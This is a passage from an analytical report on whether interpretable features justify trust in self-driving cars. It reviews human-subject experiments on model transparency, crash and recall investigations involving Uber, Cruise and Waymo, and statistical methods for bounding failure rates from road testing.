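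In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, a new combination of familiar features. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued this apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected the inflated price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices one-tenth as high, gave the same result.

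In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they learned that there was a model, and the disadvantage of the transparent model disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed weights had distracted people from the odd layout, and that making their own estimate first drew their attention back to it. The fourth experiment tested this with a written warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the transparent model less than the other one. Those who saw the warning corrected both models more, with no significant difference between the two.

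The participants were lay people pricing apartments, and a dashboard with two or three concepts may distract a driver less than a table of weights. But the result is directly relevant to unfamiliar situations, where people most need to notice that something is odd. It also suggests that a general alert for unusual scenes, like the "anomaly detection" that Urmson emphasised at Google, might help a driver more than a list of concepts, or that the list might at least need such an alert alongside it.

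The researchers themselves predicted the model's failure from its weights. They could see that it gave bathrooms too much weight and chose the unusual apartments accordingly, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model. Readable features thus helped with finding weaknesses in advance, though they hindered people who were making one decision after another.

### Cues that nobody mentioned

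People looking for weaknesses in advance don't always know what to look for. Marks and colleagues knew when they removed gender from their classifier, because they had created the bias themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a blinded test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

The researchers trained image classifiers on data in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background always accompanied one class. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if adding the cue moved more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and as sound if every cue moved less than 10%.

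In one study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: the pixels that mattered most, the training images that mattered most, or the importance of named concepts. The researchers told one group that there might be spurious cues and did not tell the other.

None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the problem. Among those who had been told, only the concept explanations helped, and only when the cue was visible, such as a tag; a blurred background remained hard to detect. This modestly favours named concepts, but the method only measures the importance of concepts someone has already chosen, so it can't reveal a cue nobody thought to name. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and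 proposes a score for comparing them. The score can show that explanations of faulty and sound models differ, but a person still has to notice the difference.

These explanations came after the decision, unlike a bottleneck's. But a bottleneck's list of concepts is also usually fixed in advance. *AnyBottle* (2026), which trains a bottleneck to match an opaque model, cautions that the bottleneck may reproduce a shortcut from that model without exposing it, and that a plausible explanation may encourage unwarranted trust. Both cautions apply to CW-Net, because it also imitates another planner.

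### Letting people correct the concepts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested bottlenecks with 705 people. In one study, participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using a model with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly, and got no feedback. The table gives the percentage of items people classified correctly.

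| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76 | 73 |
| The model's answer | 81 | 79 |
| The answer and its concepts | 83 | 82 |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83 | 83 |

Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 80%. Scores were two to four points higher when people saw the concepts with the answer than when they saw the answer alone, but none of these overall differences was statistically significant.

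The concepts helped people notice the model's errors on emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer classified 55% of the emails correctly, while those who also saw the concepts classified 68% correctly. With the sparrows, the groups did not differ significantly on the model's errors, and the model's help may have done harm. The rounded figures imply that people without a model correctly classified about 69% of the birds that it got wrong, while people who could change the concepts classified 60% correctly.

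People mostly changed concepts that had been wrongly detected. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. But about a third of participants in each study never changed any. When Bogani and colleagues left those people out of the sparrow results, accuracy rose to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. The researchers acknowledge that the people who changed concepts may have been more motivated, though the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

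The sparrow study was a favourable test for concepts because the researchers chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand. Both studies used items from the same collections as the training data, so they show how people handle a model's ordinary mistakes but provide little evidence about its mistakes in unfamiliar conditions.

### Measuring warranted trust

Warranted trust requires people to rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that people who accept every suggestion from an accurate system may score well but are only complying.

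Suppose a system is right in a share *p* of cases, and a person accepts a share *a* of its correct advice and a share *b* of its wrong advice. The person then relies on it appropriately in

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

of cases. When *p* is high, this total can rise just because the person accepts more advice of both kinds. The difference *a* − *b* shows whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

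In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI adviser was right in 75% of trials. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% when people saw only overall advice to 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of input and written explanations. But people had become more willing to follow the adviser, not better at spotting its errors. Someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often would show the same rise by accepting about 84% of it instead of 74%. If the adviser were right in only 25% of cases, as might happen in unfamiliar conditions, the same change would lower appropriate reliance by about five percentage points.

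Some studies measure only what people say about their trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), 18 people watched agents play an Atari game. Average trust on a five-point questionnaire was 3.32 with explanations and 2.6 without. The paper presents this as a significant increase, although its test gave a *p*-value of 0.058. People's predictions of how well the agents would do barely improved. The agents also played worse when the researchers removed a single enemy from the game, so greater trust in them is not obviously a good result.

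What people say can also differ from what they do. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people reported more confidence in the transparent two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, but followed both equally closely. Their third experiment measured reliance directly, by the *weight of advice*,

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|,

where *u*₁ is a person's first estimate, *m* is the model's prediction and *u*₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after the model predicts $1.4 million has given its advice a weight of 0.5. This is a measure of behaviour, but it says nothing about whether the reliance was warranted unless researchers calculate it separately for good and bad predictions.

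Bogani and colleagues' design comes closest to measuring warranted trust. In every session they included answers they knew were wrong, and they recorded what people decided. They also had a group that saw the same model's answers without the concepts. Their trust questionnaire showed no overall difference between the groups that saw the model's answers, even in the email study, where the concepts helped people resist the model's errors.

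An equivalent test for a car could use a driving simulator and matched routes like those in Fail2Drive. All the drivers would supervise the same planner, but only some would see its concepts. Researchers would count how often drivers took over before the planner would have crashed, and how often they took over unnecessarily. They would also need a third group who were shown plausible but uninformative concepts, since Koehler's finding suggests that an explanation alone may make people believe a system more.

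## Crash investigations and recalls

Official crash and recall reports describe how driving systems failed in real traffic, in situations no researcher had designed. Several of these systems had readable intermediate outputs, such as object labels and predicted paths. Such outputs can contribute to a failure, help investigators reconstruct it, or help engineers fix it, and in some cases they did all three.

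### Changing labels in the Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software recorded about her.

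The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. Measuring speed requires at least two positions, so an object with a new label often appeared to be standing still. The table shows the result for the woman, who was walking from the car's left to its right.

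| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
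| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator during that second, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

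The car still had enough room to stop while its software was predicting the wrong path. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to build up by 5 m/s² each second. At 20 metres per second, about the speed recorded, a car would need 1.4 seconds and about 26 metres to reach full braking, then another 16 metres to stop, for a total of 42 metres. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before impact, and about 46 metres away at 2.5 seconds. A correct prediction at either moment would have been early enough, ignoring processing delays.

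The software had a "pedestrian" class but never applied it to her. Even if it had, it would not have given her an explicit goal, because its path-prediction rules assigned none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. The combination of a person, a bicycle and a place without a crosswalk was also new to the software.

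The labels contributed to the failure because the software's motion history depended on them. A tracker that followed the pedestrian's successive positions regardless of label would have detected that she was crossing. Position and speed are also readable features, so the crash is evidence against this use of labels, not against readable features in general.

The recorded labels also made the fault easy to find. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had already studied this crash, so its claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

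The NTSB's probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The tablet in front of her displayed the route and the car's movement, so this crash doesn't show whether visible labels would have helped her foresee the failure. Engineers could have foreseen it from the rule about discarding history, but the NTSB found Uber's risk assessment procedures inadequate. Uber's fleet had also driven the route about 50,000 times, but that experience had not prompted a repair.

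The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, a simpler safeguard, might have been enough, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car. Volvo later simulated the braking system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. It avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

### A misread collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The woman had been crossing against the signal and had stopped in traffic. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the robotaxi correctly detected, classified and tracked both her and the other car before hitting her.

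The Cruise robotaxi's software misread the scene after the car hit the pedestrian. Carrier Management (2024) reported that most of her body was out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Her feet and lower legs were still in view of a side camera. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

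According to Cruise's recall notice to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, its software decided whether the car should pull out of traffic or stay where it was after a collision, based partly on where on the car the impact occurred. The software classified this frontal impact as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the woman along the road.

Pedestrians and collisions were both familiar to the software, but a collision with someone already low on the ground was an unusual combination. Once the car lost track of the pedestrian, nothing in its readings represented a person underneath it, which affected its choice of manoeuvre in the same way as a missing feature.

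The car chose its manoeuvre using the readable collision type, so an error in the type led to the wrong manoeuvre. The readable type also meant that Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, could trace the manoeuvre to a specific mistake. The recall notice places the fault in the "Collision Detection Subsystem", so engineers knew which part to repair. A rule that kept the car stationary until it had established what it hit would have been safer here, even with the wrong collision type.

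Readable records can support warranted trust only among people who can see them, and people outside Cruise had less information. Koopman notes that the published version of Exponent's 86-page analysis is redacted, and that safety engineering was outside the scope of both reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman.

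### A pickup truck towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight in a turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone.

In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says that its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. Waymo (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

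Vehicles usually move in line with their wheels, so a predictor could easily learn orientation as a cue to direction. Suppose the pickup was moving at 5 metres per second and pointed 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. A predictor that trusted its orientation would expect it to move sideways by

5 × 2 × sin 20° ≈ 3.4 metres

in two seconds, roughly the width of a lane. In fact it would stay in line with its earlier path. The speed and angle are invented, and the filing does not describe the calculation that Waymo's software made.

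Pickups and tow trucks are familiar, but this combination was new because the vehicle kept moving at an angle to its own body. A person could read the predicted path, but it was still wrong. Engineers learned from it which judgement to correct, and Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions. The second collision also shows how an error repeats across a fleet, because every car with the same software may make the same prediction about the same truck.

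### School buses and a wrong answer from a person

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo's software also had features to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. These features had not caused this behaviour before August 2025, when a software release changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. After the release, the system sometimes classified the car as obstructing the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on.

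The new predictions had created an unfamiliar combination inside the software, in which the rules "stop for the bus" and "get out of the way" applied at once. School buses had not changed, so this is not one of the three kinds of novelty in the outside world. An interface between modules lets engineers replace one part without rewriting the rest, but the rest may depend on how the old part behaved. Waymo's repair, which stopped the second rule from overriding the first, is easy to describe because both rules have a meaning.

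The recall did not end the incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

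The exchange resembles a concept intervention, except that the car was behaving correctly until the person gave it a false value. The simulated experts in the leakage-poisoning experiments never made this mistake. The readable question made the mistake easy to trace, but the car apparently had no check that gave enough weight to its own sensor data.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Some of the later incidents may have had other causes, as the one in Austin did, so they do not show that the rule change itself failed.

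### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The relevant feature was present and correct, but the car responded to it wrongly. Google's project had described a rule of slowing down when in doubt in 2015, but that was not enough in this case.

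Waymo's first remedy used weather controls and maps to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This made the cars less likely to encounter floodwater but did not change how the software responded to it.

Closed freeway lanes led to repeated recalls. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. In May, seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars failed to recognise the zones "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

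The first fault is an incorrect reading, and the second is a bad rule, like the one that made PlanT 2.0 depend on cones in simulation. The repair addressed both and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Cones and closure signs are familiar objects, so the unfamiliar part was probably their arrangement or something else on the road.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Its cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips across the country. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet.

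California's regulator was also concerned about a Waymo car that tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first roadblock confused him, but he slowed down because he could guess what the police wanted. A planner can track every police car correctly and still have no feature that represents why they are weaving. If that happened here, this is the clearest example of a missing feature among these cases.

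The other recall in November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. This account comes from AutoSpies, a site for car enthusiasts, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the officer was temporarily out of view.

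An officer's instruction still applies when a van drives in front of the officer, but the car seems to have treated it as valid only while the officer was visible. Similarly, Uber's software stopped using a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed. Both systems had the information they needed but stopped using it. A list of concepts recomputed from each camera image would have the same weakness, however accurate the concepts were, so the system also needs a rule for how long each concept stays true.

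### What companies disclose about their designs

The public knows Uber's classes, goals and braking rules because the NTSB investigated a death and published them. Waymo's recall filings contain much less detail. They mention judgements a person can understand, such as the predicted motion of a truck or whether the car is obstructing a bus. But the field for the defect's cause is marked "not reported" in the 2024 form on the towed pickup and is blank in the forms on school buses, flooding and construction zones.

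The filings also do not establish whether "obstructing a priority vehicle" is a quantity the software computes or a description engineers applied afterwards to a network's behaviour. The question the car sent in Austin is better evidence of a readable concept, because the answer affected what the car did.

In the forms, Waymo describes the faulty component only as a generation of its driving system. A company with an end-to-end system, in which a single network turns sensor data into a planned path, could fill in the same form in almost the same words. It might have more trouble finding the fault, because the network may produce no object labels or predicted paths to check, or may produce them only alongside its plan, as TransFuser++ does.

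### Why crash counts do not settle the question

Crash counts can reveal little about a planner, which limits their use for comparing modular and end-to-end systems. Uber's test cars, for example, had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle ran into the test car, and in two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised it. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent bollard. In the other, it hit a parked car after the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

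An attentive operator prevents some crashes that the planner would have caused, and may occasionally cause one by intervening. Waymo's cars have no one at the wheel, so a supervised end-to-end car could have fewer crashes than a Waymo even with a worse planner.

The cars also drive on different roads. Uber restricted its tests in Tempe to mapped routes, with a top speed of 45 mph and no highways. Waymo's freeway crashes necessarily stopped when it suspended freeway trips, but its software was no better at recognising a closed lane. The cars' sensors differ too. Uber's car had a lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras, so comparing it with a camera-only car would partly measure the benefit of the extra equipment.

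Crash counts also omit many of the failures described here. The flooding recall followed an event that the filing does not describe as a crash, and the closed-lane and school bus recalls involved no reported collisions. If one company reports failures like these and another reports only crashes, the more open company will appear to have the worse system.

Even a comparison that corrected for all of this would not isolate the effect of interpretability, because the companies also differ in training data, maps, computing power and how quickly they repair faults.

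### Situations handled well leave little trace

Investigators usually open a case after something goes wrong. The school bus in Austin carried cameras that photograph vehicles that fail to stop, but not those that wait properly. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. The failure rate would be 9.5% if the cars had met 200 stopped school buses, and about 0.1% if they had met 20,000. In the January incident, five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus, so the right comparison would also include how often human drivers fail to stop.

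Readable outputs may affect which failures become well known. Suppose two fleets each meet 1,000 unfamiliar situations. The fleet with readable outputs fails in 20 and the opaque fleet in 40. Investigators can explain 15 of the first fleet's failures, because they have labels and predicted paths to examine, but only 10 of the second's. A collection of well-explained failures would contain more cases from the readable fleet, although that fleet failed half as often. These numbers are invented, but the same bias may affect this section, because all its cases come from systems with at least some outputs that people could interpret.

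Companies have a reason to publicise their successes. The story of the woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck became famous because Google's project told it, and readers cannot tell from it how many odd encounters went less well.

A more useful record would include every encounter of a given kind, such as every towed vehicle a fleet met, whatever the car did. Companies could probably compile part of this record already. Waymo found its first known school bus failure, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring, although it had not led to a citation.

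## Test statistics: how far finite experience can support trust

Even if companies recorded every encounter their cars had, the record would be finite. A car can drive for years without a serious failure and still be more dangerous than a human driver. The longer the record and the more closely future driving resembles it, the less danger remains possible.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still credible after a clean run:

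(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. This means a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing those trials without failing. The probability that the system is that safe can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

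In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to travel 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

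A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if driverless cars had a death rate 20% below the human one, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

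The safety standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula to determine when test driving can stop. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that the result applies to real roads only if the test routes sufficiently cover the relevant hazards, including unknown ones.

### The driverless record so far

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This would almost have met the target of 275 million if there had been no deaths, but *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports one in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was struck by another car. If that was the only death, the upper bound is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human figure. The comparison is rough because the human figure includes freeways and country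 roads. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made an independent comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), based on about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The last row of the table shows the crash rates from that study, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

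| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Serious enough to report to the police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even the upper 95% bound on the crash rate, given three crashes, is only about 0.03 per million miles, so chance can't explain the difference.

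IIHS did its own analysis but had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, because companies do not have to report how far their cars drive. For the same reason, it could not calculate crash rates for other companies. Its researchers also had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and they kept 22% of the 736 they considered.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. As with Uber's test cars, most of these crashes happened when another vehicle ran into the driverless one, in 48 cases from behind.

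Waymo's safety record supports considerable trust in its cars on the city streets they already serve, whether or not anyone can interpret the features their software has learned. But that record took hundreds of millions of miles to collect. The hope is that interpretable features could justify trust after far less testing.

### Same software, same mix, independent miles

The zero-failure bound applies to future driving only if the software stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explicitly requires this when test results are used in a reliability claim. Waymo combines the miles of all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few miles for each one. If a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks, each version covers 20 million miles. If no deaths occur in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 15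 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

Miles driven before a change can still help engineers estimate a car's safety if they have evidence about how the change affects the failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops a method that uses such partial knowledge for new software and new environments. Engineers using it would still need a reason to believe that an update had not made the car worse. One update did make Waymo's cars worse near school buses.

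The mix of situations also has to stay the same. The overall failure rate is an average,

*p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the share of driving in situation *i* and *p*ᵢ is the failure rate in that situation. Suppose a car crashes once in 10 million miles on dry roads and once in 100,000 miles on flooded ones. If 0.1% of its miles are on flooded roads, it has about 1.1 crashes per 10 million miles. In a city where the share is 5%, it has about six, with exactly the same software.

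A company can reduce this problem by restricting where its cars drive, but the cars must also behave safely when they reach those limits. Understanding AI describes a car not qualified for freeways that entered one because of a routing error and stopped in a traffic lane.

Finally, the trials have to be independent. A thousand trips through the same junction in the same weather provide less evidence than a thousand different trips. Cars with the same software also tend to repeat each other's mistakes. In the extreme case where miles come in groups of 100 that all succeed or all fail together, *n* miles count as only *n*/100 trials, and the bound rises from 3/*n* to 300/*n*. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how assessors can include doubts about independence in their calculations.

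### Starting with knowledge of the design

An assessor who already has good reason to think a system is safe needs less testing to confirm it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses *conservative Bayesian inference* to take such prior beliefs into account. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible.

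A simple version shows how much this could save. Let *b* be the human death rate. Suppose that inspecting the design justifies a confidence of θ that the car's rate is at most *b*/10. The most pessimistic belief compatible with this is that the rate is exactly *b*/10 with probability θ, and otherwise just above *b*. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *b* is

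θ exp(−*nb*/10) / [θ exp(−*nb*/10) + (1 − θ) exp(−*nb*)].

The assessor's degree of belief reaches 95% after about 76 million miles if θ = 90%, but only after about 300 million if θ = 50%, so the required mileage depends strongly on the starting confidence. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 275 million miles calculated earlier, because the 95% there was not a degree of belief.

This is the most direct way interpretable features could replace testing, but θ is hard to justify. The assessor would need to be 90% confident that the car causes no more than about one death per billion miles, and nobody can tell that from a list of concept names. The names can also be wrong, as the experiments on leakage and reasoning shortcuts showed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives verified properties of a car's learning algorithms and safety subsystems as examples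 of suitable prior evidence. A proof about a readable controller, like the one for the racing program, could therefore increase confidence, but only in the part of the system it covers.

### Estimating what has not happened yet

A clean record provides little information about rare situations. Suppose a car always fails in a situation that arises once in a million encounters. It still has a 37% chance of completing a million encounters without a failure.

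Waymo argues that its cars could not have such low crash rates if they couldn't handle many of the challenging situations that people face. This is convincing for hazards that its fleet meets regularly, such as pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars, but much less convincing for rare ones. Waymo's cars have about 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles. If they always had an injury crash in a situation that arises once in that distance, the total would rise to 68, which is too small a change to notice.

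Good and Turing found a way to estimate how common unseen events are. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), they developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. If *n* is the number of observations and *N*₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once, the estimated probability that the next observation is of a new type is

*N*₁/*n*.

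We can see why by removing one observation at random and treating it as the next one. Its type is absent from the rest only if it occurred exactly once, and the chance of this is *N*₁/*n*. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the mathematics and states that, on average, the estimate is very close to the true probability.

Suppose a fleet records a million encounters, and 400 types of encounter occur exactly once. About one in 2,500 of its next encounters should then be of a new type. If the fleet has 100,000 encounters a day, about 40 of them should be of types it has not recorded before.

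*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to types that a system has seen too rarely for reliable use. This extension is more useful for testing because one successful encounter hardly shows that a car can handle a situation.

The estimate gives the total probability of new situations, but not what they are or how dangerous they will be. A company could learn more by recording how its cars handled each type of situation the first time they encountered it. Both measures assume that the mix of situations stays the same, so they don't apply to a city with different roads and weather.

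Someone also has to decide what counts as a type. If every difference in lighting creates a new type, almost every encounter is new. A sensible alternative is to treat each combination of named concept values as a type. Engineers could then list the combinations missing from their tests.

But this count would not capture missing features. The fleet would record the duck chase as another familiar encounter, so the estimate would understate how common novelty is.

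### Error in a changed domain

When conditions change, the error rate from testing no longer applies directly. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of change. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the rule linking them to the right answer does not, as when a dog appears in a raincoat. In *semantic shift*, the rule changes. The paper's example is a classifier for cats and dogs that is shown a fox.

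A well-known result by Ben-David and colleagues limits how much worse a classifier *h* can do after either kind of change. If S is the old domain and T the new one,

error_T(*h*) ≤ error_S(*h*) + ½*d*(S, T) + λ.

The term ½*d* measures how much the old and new domains differ for the kind of classifier in use. Two such classifiers may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and ½*d* is the largest such gap over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier of this kind could achieve on both domains. If the error on the old domain is 2%, ½*d* is 15 percentage points and λ is 3%, the error on the new domain is at most 20%.

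An engineer can estimate *d* from unlabelled images of both domains, which is feasible for a city that the company has already photographed. Nobody can estimate *d* for unrecorded conditions, because there are no images to compare. The term λ also depends on the correct labels in the new domain. Without *d* and λ, the formula cannot rule out an error rate of 100%.

Interpretable features could make the bound smaller. If a planner receives only yes-or-no concepts, *d* depends on the concept values, not the images, so a new background that doesn't affect those values leaves *d* at zero.

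A duck that doesn't affect the readings also leaves *d* at zero. But the same concept values now require a different action, and this increases λ, which nobody can measure without labelled examples from the new domain. A small *d* is therefore reassuring only if the concept list is complete and the readings are correct.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works with any model, interpretable or not.

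Suppose an engineer wants sets of answers that include the right one 90% of the time and has 99 labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each example, the engineer calculates a score for how poorly the model predicted the right answer, such as one minus the probability it gave to that answer. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new image, the system outputs every answer whose score is at or below the threshold, so the output might be "cyclist or pedestrian".

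If the new image comes from the same range of situations as the 99 examples, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer. More precisely, the examples must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The guarantee still holds for a poor model, but its sets are larger.

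The 90% is an average over all situations. If 95% of scenes are in daylight and the sets are right in 94% of those, they could be right in only 14% of night scenes and still average 90%.

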